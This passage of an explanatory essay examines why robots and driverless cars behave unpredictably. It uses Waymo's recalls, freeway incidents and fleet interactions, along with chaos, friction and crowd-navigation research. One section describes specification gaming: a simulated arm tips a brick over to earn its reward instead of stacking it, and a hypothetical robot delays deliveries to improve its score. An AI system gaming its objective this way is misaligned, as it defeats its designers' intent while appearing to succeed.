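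The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as about 2 million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The fault probably occurred more often than that, since police do not see every offence. A single event could still be very dangerous. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes a car in Austin that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing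 the street.

Wrong priorities may also have contributed to a later Waymo fault, in which cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

### A brick upside down

Designers can give a robot an objective, which is a score to maximise, and let a computer search for behaviour that scores highly, instead of writing a rule for every situation. The robot may then find a way of scoring well that nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming.

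*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes how a simulated robot arm was trained to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. One version of the score rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. Stacking the brick raises its bottom face, so the score seemed a good measure of success. The arm learned to tip the red brick over instead, which was easier than stacking and also earned a reward, because the bottom face then pointed upwards, well above the table.

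In Zave and Jackson's terms, the researchers had relied on the assumption that whenever the red brick's bottom face is high, the brick is on top of the blue one. This was true for every way of raising the brick that they had in mind, but the computer also searched through others. Such searching makes objectives harder to get right than rules in one respect. A false assumption behind a rule does no harm until a situation happens to arise where it fails, but a computer looking for a high score may find such a situation and bring it about.

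The linen robot could do something similar. Suppose its designers score it on the average time between leaving the laundry and reaching the ward. The robot can improve its average by waiting in the laundry until the corridors clear after the morning rush, but the wards would run out of sheets while it waits. The designers could prevent this by starting the clock when the laundry worker loads the cabinet, but they would still have to anticipate other loopholes.

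### Writing more rules

Each of these failures looks easy to repair with another rule once someone has seen it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, expects driverless taxis to improve in roughly this way. He calls driving a social behaviour with "a million more what-ifs", and expects companies to solve them as they come, "recall by recall", much as human drivers learn. Unlike human drivers, the companies can use a software update to correct one car's mistake across the whole fleet. This approach works better the more situations each repair covers.

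Waymo updated its software so that its cars would no longer prioritise getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update, which also improved other behaviour around school buses, reached all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. It resolved the conflict the engineers had found, but cars went on passing school buses. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district issued a twentieth citation after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board said in March 2026 that it was investigating another case from that January.

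NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the recall repair was complete. On 6 November 2026, it opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to establish whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The finding does not yet show that the repair failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the query opened almost a year after the repair. With invented figures of 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year, most incidents would come after the repair even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026. But the company had described a particular fault and reported that every car had the remedy, and the behaviour still continued. The later incidents may have had other causes. So may some of the earlier ones,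 since The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counts six cases in Atlanta "since May" 2025, a period that starts more than three months before the release that Waymo blames.

The repair for hand signals took longer. According to AutoSpies, Waymo began sending it out in mid-September 2026, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that the recall applied to 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole driverless fleet. The repair is meant to make the cars respond better to people directing traffic. Suppose it applies the rule for human drivers, that a car stopped by an officer waits until an officer releases it. That would have prevented the crash in May. But if the officer drives away because the traffic lights are working again, the car will keep waiting. The designers then need another rule for deciding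 when an order has lapsed, based on further assumptions about how officers behave when they leave. Hogan adds other cases, such as a person who waves a car through a red light but is not a police officer, or an officer who directs a car onto a highway it is not allowed to use.

Repairs can also make something else worse. To protect a visitor who walks towards the linen robot at 1.2 metres per second, the designers would have to increase the braking distance from 1.2 metres to 1.95. A wedge-shaped scanner zone would then cover 2.6 times as much floor. In a crowded lift lobby, the robot would detect people in that zone far more often and stand still for even longer.

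Checking for conflicts becomes harder as rules accumulate. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 100 rules form 4,950. Many pairs are harmless, and a computer can check a good number of them if the rules are precise enough. But checking the pairs once would not have protected Waymo, because its two rules conflicted only after a change to the software that predicts what other road users will do. The engineers would have had to repeat the check after that change, using situations that included a stopped school bus and the new, mistaken predictions about it.

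Writing rules reduces the number of failures, especially if designers deal with the most common ones first, and can help them estimate how often the robot will fail. But they still cannot predict which assumption will fail next. Some designers therefore add a general rule for whatever they have missed, such as stopping when the robot is unsure. However, a robot can be wrong without being unsure, as when the car in Austin drove on because the junction looked clear.

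A hospital can also change the building, or the way people work in it, so that the assumptions become true. It can have cleaners close a corridor while the floor is wet, or paint a line around the area where the cabinet turns. Each measure makes the hospital a little more like the fenced factory floor, but closing the corridor relies on the cleaners to remember the barrier every time.

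## Situations that nobody listed

A barrier around a wet floor helps the linen robot because someone anticipated that floors would sometimes be wet. A more ambitious design team could try to list every situation the robot will meet and decide in advance what it should do in each.

### Ordinary things in combination

Most entries on a list of situations a robot might encounter would be familiar. A design team might describe each encounter in a corridor by eight features: the corridor's width, the state of the floor, the light, the number of people ahead, what they are doing, the objects along the wall, which doors are open and what the robot is carrying. If each feature has five possible values, there are 5^8 = 390,625 different situations.

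With 25 encounters on each of its 40 daily trips, the robot has 1,000 encounters a day, so it would need 391 days to meet every situation once, even if none repeated. If the situations were equally likely and came in random order, it would need about 5.3 million encounters, or more than 14 years, because towards the end almost every encounter would repeat an earlier one.

Engineers don't have to examine every combination of features, since the robot should slow down for a trolley whether the light is bright or dim. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that most failures in the programs studied depended on only one or two conditions, and none on more than six. Eight features with five possible values each form 28 pairs of features and 700 pairs of values. Each test covers 28 of those value pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen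 tests can cover all 700.

This shortcut only works for features on the list. It would miss the patient whose plastered leg stuck out above the scanner's plane, because none of the eight features describes height. The team could add height as a ninth feature, but only if somebody thought of it. Listing features takes far less work than listing situations, but designers can leave one out just as easily.

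### Rare events that happen every day

Designers leave other situations off the list because each seems too unlikely to include. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, each with a chance of one in 10 million per encounter. The linen robot would meet any particular kind about once in 27 years, so a designer could reasonably ignore it. But the chance of meeting any of the 10,000 kinds is one in 1,000 per encounter, so the robot would meet one a day on average.

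A distribution has a heavy tail when rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. Koopman (2018), in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, argues that a heavy tail of surprises could limit how safe driverless cars become if their makers fix each problem as it appears. If there were only ten kinds of odd event, each with a chance of one in 10,000, the linen robot would still meet one a day, but ten repairs would remove the problem. With 10,000 kinds, a hundred repairs would remove only 1% of it, and the next odd event would almost certainly be of a kind the engineers had never seen.

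Here too, much depends on how many kinds of event each repair covers. If each covered a hundred different kinds, a hundred repairs would deal with all 10,000. The linen robot's stopping rule works for any object ahead, whether or not anyone has listed it. Broad rules can cause problems, such as the queue at the lifts, but they are the main reason robots can cope with new situations.

According to Liu and Feng (2024) in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain no information about them. A system that learns from data therefore has very few useful examples, even when only one kind of event matters. If a certain near-miss happens once in a million encounters, a fleet with 50,000 encounters a day will record one every 20 days on average and need about five and a half years to collect a hundred. Engineers can simulate the near-miss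 to get more examples, but only if they already know it happens.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that a road vehicle causes when none of its parts has broken. It sorts situations by whether the designers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The grid below applies these categories to the linen robot.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
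| **Known** | A trolley against the wall, which the robot passes slowly | A wet floor, on which the robot needs more room to stop |
| **Unknown** | A brass band in the entrance hall, for which the robot would simply wait | A leg in plaster above the scanner's plane, before the first accident |

Engineers look for unknown hazards by analysing the design, running tests and watching the robot in use. When they find one, they can redesign the robot or restrict where it works. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but it does not require engineers to find every unknown hazard. That evidence is difficult to provide for situations that nobody has thought of.

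### Counting what the record has missed

A method from statistics can estimate how often the robot will meet something new. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). If a record contains N encounters, and N₁ kinds of situation appear in it exactly once, then

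chance that the next encounter is of a kind never seen ≈ N₁ / N.

A fleet of driverless taxis might have a record of 10,000 encounters in which 40 kinds appear exactly once. An encounter picked at random from the record has a 40 in 10,000 chance, or 0.4%, of being one of those 40, and so of being a kind that is missing from the other 9,999. If the fleet's next encounter comes from the same mixture of situations, the chance that it will be a new kind is about the same.

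A fleet with 50,000 encounters a day should therefore have about 200 a day of kinds that are not in the record. These may include fewer than 200 different kinds, since several cars may meet the same one.

The estimate also helps distinguish Koopman's heavy tail from a short list of problems. If the linen robot could meet only ten kinds of odd event, each with a chance of one in 10,000 per encounter, each kind would appear about ten times in the first 100,000 encounters. Almost none would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be nearly zero. If the same total chance were spread over 10,000 rarer kinds, the robot would also meet about 100 odd events, but nearly all would be of different kinds and the estimate would still be 0.1%.

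The method assumes that the next encounters will come from the same mixture as the recorded ones, so engineers can learn little about freeways from a record of city streets, or about floods from a record of a dry summer. It also assumes that encounters are independent of one another, and that someone notices and records each odd event and sorts the events into kinds consistently. Engineers will find more new kinds if they distinguish lanes closed by cones, signs, barriers and police cars than if they treat every closed lane as the same kind.

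Even a perfect estimate would predict only the rate at which new situations occur, not what they are. It also would not show how many are hazardous, because it covers the whole bottom row of the grid.

### Closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes began with something every designer of driverless cars expects. The company first offered the public freeway rides in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reports that its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master".

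The recall filing that NHTSA published lists 13 entries into construction zones the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area instead entered lanes under construction by driving between cones that closed the adjacent lane. A passenger in one May incident described construction signs, lights and police in the distance and said the car sped up, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

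Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 17 June it filed recall 26E035 with NHTSA, covering 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, all its driverless cars had new software intended to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow a car that might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones sooner and let remote staff give more help to cars that had entered one. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides resumed from 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

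The entries resumed in the autumn. According to AutoSpies's summary of the later recall filing, there were eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for example so that workers can clear debris further on. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down. Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain on 6 November. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

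On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a statement in which the department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The department also said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

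Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in all five markets where they had used them. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086 over closed freeway lanes and said it was still working on a remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

Waymo had clearly foreseen construction zones, since its June update improved the software's existing ability to recognise them. But it apparently had not anticipated every way a car could fail to treat a closed lane as closed. In Phoenix, the cars passed a closure sign on a ramp, and in the Bay Area they went between cones in the next lane. In the traffic break, the closure had no fixed edge because the police cars closing the road were moving.

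Waymo attributes the November recall to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times. The details of each closure may be unusual, but closed lanes are an ordinary part of freeway driving. A planning team could list "construction zone", tick it off after many successful encounters and still know little about the next one.

Waymo's cars had at least 24 closed-lane incidents in eight months, some of them after the June repair, so the repair had not removed the problem. The counts alone do not show whether it reduced the rate, which also depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they passed. Both numbers may have grown, because Waymo had added Austin to its freeway markets by November.

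They also show why the independence assumption matters. Of the 13 spring incidents, 12 happened on two days, probably because several cars met the same closures. If an unfamiliar kind of closure enters the record five times on its first night, it never counts as a kind seen exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be too low. Engineers could reduce this error by counting each closure once, however many cars drove into it.

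### Water, smoke and sand

Some cars in the closed lanes may not have recognised what was in front of them, but a car in San Antonio, Texas, got into trouble on a flooded road that it had recognised. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Its designers had evidently thought of floods, but the car's response suited a puddle better than a road it could not cross. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

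Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, issued a software recall in July 2026 over problems its cars might have with smoke. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*, links the recall to NHTSA's recent call for such companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies. A large fleet spread over several cities will probably encounter thick smoke fairly often, even though most drivers rarely do.

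The Ingenuity helicopter, which flew on Mars from 2021, had trouble navigating over ground with too few visible features. It estimated its movement by tracking features such as pebbles with a downward-facing camera. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had designed the system for flat, well-textured ground and planned at most five test flights in 30 days. The design was adequate for the first five flights, but the helicopter kept working and NASA kept flying it.

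By its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, the helicopter was flying over steep and almost featureless sand ripples. NASA describes what probably happened in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to follow. The helicopter landed while still moving sideways too fast, hit the slope of a ripple and tilted sharply, which overloaded its fast-spinning rotor blades and snapped all four. The investigators had no eyewitnesses and no flight recorder to recover, so they presented this as the most likely of several explanations.

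The designers knew that Ingenuity needed textured ground. It failed because it had gone far beyond the mission they designed it for, which was a reasonable risk to take. A helicopter that stayed over pebbles would have lasted longer but explored less. By the last flight, Ingenuity could no longer stay over pebbles because an emergency landing had left it among the ripples. That flight was a short vertical hop to find out where it was.

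### Keeping the robot somewhere simpler

An obvious remedy in these cases is to keep robots in places where they work well. Waymo chose to drive on freeways. If it had stayed on city streets, its cars would have had none of the 24 closed-lane incidents, and its engineers would not have needed to imagine every way a freeway might be closed.

The Good-Turing estimate shows how much a narrower domain can help. If 24 of the 40 kinds seen exactly once in the record had occurred on freeways, and freeways had accounted for only 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters, excluding freeways would leave 16 such kinds in 9,000 encounters. The estimated chance that a new encounter is of an unrecorded kind would then be about 0.18%. (This ignores any kind that appeared once on a freeway and once in the city.) Reducing the fleet's encounters by a tenth, from 50,000 to 45,000 a day, would reduce the unrecorded situations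 it meets by more than half, from about 200 to about 80 a day.

Narrowing works best when the robot can check the boundary without interpreting what it sees. "No freeways" is such a boundary, because the car can compare its position with a map. A car that stays off freeways will never enter a closed freeway lane, even if its cameras would miss the closure. "Not during visiting hours" is another, because the linen robot only needs a clock.

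"Freeways, except closed lanes" is a different sort of boundary because the car has to recognise that a lane is closed to stay inside it, and that ability may have failed in May. Excluding closed lanes from the written domain does not improve the car's ability to detect them. The restriction of 6 November did not prevent the incidents three days later, evidently because it was not narrow enough or not easy enough for the cars to follow.

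Better information from outside the car can help. If a hypothetical fleet approaches 200 closed lanes a month and fails to recognise 2% of them, it will enter four a month, or 48 a year. If road agencies announce 90% of the closures early enough for the company to map them, the cars have to recognise only the other 20 each month, and entries fall to about five a year. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because unannounced closures, such as those after a crash, may have fewer cones and signs and so be harder to recognise.

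California now lets emergency officials draw such boundaries themselves. Under rules approved in April 2026, they can order a company to clear its driverless cars from an area within two minutes, according to the journalist Lear Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The cars then don't have to detect the closure themselves, but somebody has to send the order. Two minutes is also long enough for a car on a freeway to travel two miles at 60 miles per hour.

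A robot can also end up outside its domain because conditions change around it. The freeway was open when the Waymo car joined it, and the police then created a traffic break in front of the car. In the hospital, a cleaner mops the floor around the linen robot. In both cases, the robot needs a safe way to return to its domain or stop. Stopping may be safe in a corridor but can cause a crash on a freeway.

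Flooding also changes where self-driving cars can operate safely. On the day its car drove into the water, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was more likely. NHTSA noted that this was an interim measure and asked the company to describe a final remedy. A month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, as SFist (2026) reports. The first restriction had left too many wet roads open. Suspending service across whole cities meant that the cars could not misjudge where they were allowed to drive, but it also left passengers without a service.

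Each exclusion therefore makes the robot less useful, and the easiest ones to enforce often reduce its usefulness the most. Waymo's cars returned to city streets, which still have floods, school buses and police officers directing traffic. To get back onto California's freeways, the company must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and, in CBS News' summary, "other roadway situations".

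## How physics and other agents make a robot's path hard to foretell

The linen robot can take a path that nobody predicted even when the floor is dry and the corridor contains only things its designers listed. This can happen even if its program hasn't changed since the day before and the designers know its starting position to within a millimetre. Their forecast fails because small differences grow, some through the physics of wheels and contact, and others because the people and machines around the robot react to what it does.

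### Small errors that grow

Some errors grow slowly enough to be harmless. If the linen robot drives straight and its designers know its heading to within a tenth of a degree, their forecast of its sideways position is off by at most 1.7 centimetres after 10 metres and 17 centimetres after 100. Measuring the heading ten times more accurately would let them forecast ten times as far with the same error.

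Other errors multiply, such as those in the direction of a small round robot that drives straight until it hits a post and then bounces off like a billiard ball. Suppose the posts stand two metres apart and the robot's centre is 20 centimetres from the post's centre when they touch. Because the surfaces are round, a slightly different point of impact sends the robot off in a quite different direction, and each bounce makes an error in its direction about 20 times larger. An error of a thousandth of a degree grows to 0.02 degrees after one bounce, 0.4 after two and 8 after three, and the forecast is useless after the fourth.

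When errors multiply at a steady rate λ, an initial error δ grows to δe^(λt) after t seconds. The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a system is chaotic if λ is positive while the motion stays within bounds. A forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon,

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

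which Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, give for chaotic systems in general.

Suppose errors grow at a rate λ of 2 per second, doubling every 0.35 seconds, and the largest acceptable error, Δ, is 1 metre. A forecaster who knows the starting position to within a millimetre can predict about 3.5 seconds ahead. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely, to within a micrometre, only doubles the horizon to 6.9 seconds. Halving λ would also double the horizon, using the original measurement. Designers may therefore gain more by making the robot's motion less sensitive to its starting position than by buying better sensors.

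Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth in learned policies. They used three training methods on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The trained policies were fixed, and both they and the simulator were deterministic. Yet when the researchers tilted the walking figure's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start, its movements were very different after 50 steps.

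All three methods gave a positive λ for standing, walking and running. On simpler tasks, such as balancing the pole, two of the methods gave a negative λ, so small differences died out, while the third produced slightly chaotic behaviour. With no control, λ was zero in every task, so the policies had changed how errors grew.

A chaotic policy can still perform well. The third method averaged about 949 out of 1,000 for walking, although nobody could have forecast its steps far ahead from an approximate starting position. But a good average does not guarantee that every run will go well. With one of the other methods, tiny changes to the starting position sometimes made the walking score much worse.

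Young and Pugeault also changed the third method's training to penalise divergence. For standing, this reduced λ from 0.169 to 0.065 with little loss of score. The lower λ would make the horizon about 2.6 times longer. For walking, λ fell by only 13%, and it rose on one of the seven tasks.

Those results come from simulations. In *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, Nehmzow and Walker instead computed the exponent from robot trajectories observed in experiments. They found that changing the robot's task affected its behaviour far more noticeably than changing its environment. In the same corridor, the path of a robot that follows the wall may therefore be much easier to forecast than that of one that weaves between trolleys.

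### What happens on contact

Physical contact can make two nearly identical runs diverge immediately. Friction holds an object still until the push on it exceeds a limit, and then it slides. A gripper holds a bottle or lets it slip, and a walking robot's foot lands on a step or misses it. Runs that start similarly usually end similarly if they fall on the same side of such a threshold, but they can end completely differently if they fall on opposite sides.

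Suppose the linen robot coasts towards a lift whose floor is 2 centimetres higher than the lobby. Ignoring energy losses, it needs a speed of √(2 × 9.8 × 0.02), or about 0.63 metres per second, to climb the step. At 0.64 metres per second it rolls into the lift, and at 0.62 it rolls back into the lobby. Designers who know its speed to within 0.05 metres per second can predict that it will enter the lift at 1 metre per second, but they can't predict whether it will enter at about 0.63.

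Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, analysed an experiment in which a robot arm pushed a block with a thin rod 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. Each push covered 15 centimetres at 2 centimetres per second, and the arm then dragged the block back. The pushes were identical relative to the block, but the block's rotation varied. On plywood, it turned by about 69 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 degrees. The standard deviation was 4.5 degrees on polyurethane and 1.3 degrees on Delrin, a hard plastic.

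Much of this variation arose because dragging the block back did not restore its original orientation on the surface, and the surfaces resisted sliding more in some directions than in others, as wood does along and across the grain. When Ma and Rodriguez accounted for the starting orientation, the typical error in predicting the turn fell from 4.7 to 2.1 degrees on plywood and from 4.5 to 1.1 degrees on polyurethane. A simulation that made the usual assumption of equal friction in every direction had produced 500 identical paths, so a designer who relied on it would have expected no variation.

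The correction hardly helped on the other two surfaces. The error stayed at 1.3 degrees on Delrin and fell only from 3.2 to 3.0 degrees on ABS, another plastic. On both, dragging kept returning the block to much the same orientation, so hundreds of pushes wore the same area and changed the friction during the experiment. Ma and Rodriguez conclude that such variability is explainable but unavoidable in practice. A hospital robot would have the same difficulty, because its tyres and the floor polish also wear.

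Engineers can still predict how widely the results will vary. Bauza and Rodriguez (2017), in *A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing*, trained a model to predict a pushed object's most likely movement and its variability, and checked the predicted variability against repeated pushes. A designer with such a model can leave enough room around the object for most outcomes without knowing which one will occur.

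### A message that arrives a millisecond late

The robot's own computer is another source of variation, because its programs run at the same time but at different speeds. They also exchange messages without waiting for one another, as Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues explain in *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing. Two runs of the same software may therefore process the same events in a different order.

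Suppose a child steps into the corridor. If the object detector's report reaches the linen robot's planner a millisecond before the planner starts a new plan, that plan takes the child into account. If the report arrives a millisecond after the planner has started, the robot travels 15 centimetres further during the extra tenth of a second it waits for a plan that includes the child. Which happens may depend on what else the computer was doing.

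Usually, 15 centimetres makes little difference, but it could lead the robot to pass in front of the child instead of behind, and the child might then stop or turn back. Engineers can remove much of this variation by running the programs in a fixed order on a fixed timetable. But the timetable has to leave enough time for the slowest case, so the robot often waits when it could have acted sooner.

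### People who step aside

A visitor in a corridor changes her path when she sees a robot coming, whereas a block moves only when something pushes it. What the robot senses next therefore depends partly on how it has just moved. If the designers record a month of corridor traffic before installing the robot, their data won't show how people move around it.

Trautman and Krause studied how this affects robots in crowds in *Unfreezing the robot*. A robot "freezes" when its planner finds every path too dangerous and stops it, even though a person could easily walk through. One cause is that a cautious forecast of where someone will be widens with time. Suppose a visitor half a metre wide walks down the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide, and the robot assumes that she may drift up to half a metre to either side each second. After 0.7 seconds, the strip she might occupy is 1.2 metres wide,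 which leaves 60 centimetres on each side. A robot 60 centimetres wide that avoids every place she might reach then has no safe way past her.

Better forecasts of each person would only partly solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast of where everyone else will go, unless its program also models how people and robots cooperate. Suppose three nurses are walking abreast, too close together for the robot to pass between them. Given a perfect forecast of their paths, the robot waits, and because it waits, they stay abreast and the forecast comes true. If it had crept forward, they would probably have moved apart. The designers cannot forecast the nurses' movements first and choose the robot's action afterwards, because each depends on the other.

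A robot programmed to expect people to make room can get through a crowd, but a visitor reading her phone will not make room, and a patient with a drip stand may be unable to. Making the robot bolder also changes how people behave around it, so the designers cannot simply reuse their observations of the more timid version. Standing still also causes problems. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo representative says that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

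In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) describe a program that keeps a robot away from places where it might freeze. The program forecasts pedestrians' paths and steers around areas where the robot could get stuck or be in the way. It also limits how sharply the robot turns, so that its sensors keep nearby obstacles in view. The researchers report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods in difficult simulated and indoor tests. This is useful, but steering around a crowd requires space, which a hospital corridor with beds along one wall may not have.

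### Cars that honk at one another

Robots also react to other robots. In the summer of 2024, people living beside a Waymo car park in San Francisco began hearing the driverless cars honk at one another at night. One resident told the Los Angeles Times that it happened "multiple times a day, at all hours" (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024).

*San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won't stop honking* (Marcus, 2024) reports Waymo's explanation that it had recently given its cars a rule to honk if another car reversed too close, which helped to prevent low-speed collisions. Waymo said the rule worked well in the city, but the company "didn't quite anticipate" how often it would apply in its own car parks. On a street, a car rarely reverses towards a Waymo car, and a human driver who does so can hear the horn and stop. In the car park,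 many driverless cars manoeuvred close together and set off one another's horns.

A test with one or two cars would probably not have revealed the problem. With two cars, there are two ways for one to honk at the other. With 40, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560, although only cars near each other can trigger the rule. Someone who knew the rule and thought about a full car park could have foreseen the noise, since it did not depend on chaos or unusual physics. Waymo stopped most of it with a software update within weeks.

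Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) point out in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* that a team of robots might behave differently from each robot in it, so engineers may need separate methods to check the team. This can matter even for a fleet of taxis that do not work as a team, because the cars may need the same stretch of road or the same human helpers.

Waymo's cars needed the same helpers on a Saturday in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when its service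 was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

The size of a fleet can affect how long its cars stand still, even when every car follows the same rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's staff can answer 40 requests a minute and each car asks for help after every 20 minutes of driving. With 500 cars, the staff receive at most 25 requests a minute and can usually answer quickly. With 1,000 cars, they would receive 50 a minute if every car kept moving, so requests pile up until about 200 cars are standing still, each for about five minutes. The other 800 then generate 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer.

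The stopped cars can then block one another, as Smith noticed some driverless taxis doing in images of the power cut (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). He suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

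A smaller jam may have had a similar cause. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, relays a driver's video of 23 Waymo cars queuing behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because none would cross a double solid line to pass it. That explanation is unconfirmed, but if it is right, each car lengthened the queue by obeying a reasonable traffic rule.

### When steering back works

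Engineers can reduce some of these difficulties with feedback control. The linen robot's controller keeps steering it back towards its intended line, so errors shrink. If it corrects them at a rate k, a sideways error e₀ falls to e₀e^(−kt) after t seconds, which is the earlier growth law with a negative λ. With k = 1 per second, an error of 20 centimetres falls to about 1 centimetre in three seconds.

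The designers can even predict a limit without knowing every disturbance. Suppose an uneven load and sloping floors push the robot sideways at a varying speed d, which never exceeds D = 2 centimetres per second in either direction. The error e then changes at the rate

de/dt = −ke + d.

Whenever the error is larger than D/k, which is 2 centimetres here, the steering outweighs the push and the error shrinks, so the robot settles to within about 2 centimetres of its line. Nobody can predict each wobble, but the designers can say that the robot will fit through a doorway that leaves 5 centimetres of clearance on each side.

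Even a chaotic robot may stay within useful limits. In Young and Pugeault's pole-balancing task, the method that produced slight chaos kept the cart and pole moving within a region that earned a high score. A forecaster could reasonably expect the pole to stay up without knowing which way it would lean a minute later.

Flexible hardware can let designers tolerate much larger errors in the position of a gripper's fingers, because it reduces the force that each error adds. Suppose a gripper closes 2 millimetres too far on a bottle. If the fingers and bottle together have a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, the error adds 200 newtons of force, which might crush the bottle. With soft pads that reduce the stiffness to 1 newton per millimetre, it adds only 2 newtons.

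Feedback stops helping once an error has caused a switch that the robot cannot reverse. If the linen robot rolls back from the lift, it can try again at a higher speed, so its destination remains predictable even though its arrival time does not. A gripper that drops a glass cannot recover it by closing its fingers. Corrections also have to happen in time. A slip that lasts 20 milliseconds is usually over before a planner running 10 times a second can react, whereas a controller running 200 times a second has about four chances to tighten the grip.

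People make a robot's path hard to predict for a different reason, which is that they also correct their own course. When a visitor and the linen robot meet head-on, both may move to the same side, notice, and then both move to the other. If each chose a side at random every time, they would clash on half of their attempts, and one meeting in 32 would still be unresolved after five. This could happen even if the robot steered perfectly, because a clash depends on the visitor's choice of side as well as the robot's.

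The designers can reduce this uncertainty by making the robot always keep to the right. Porters who see it every day will learn to pass on the other side, which will make their movements easier to forecast. A visitor who has never seen the robot may still step the wrong way, so it has to be able to stop.

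## Behaviour learned from data

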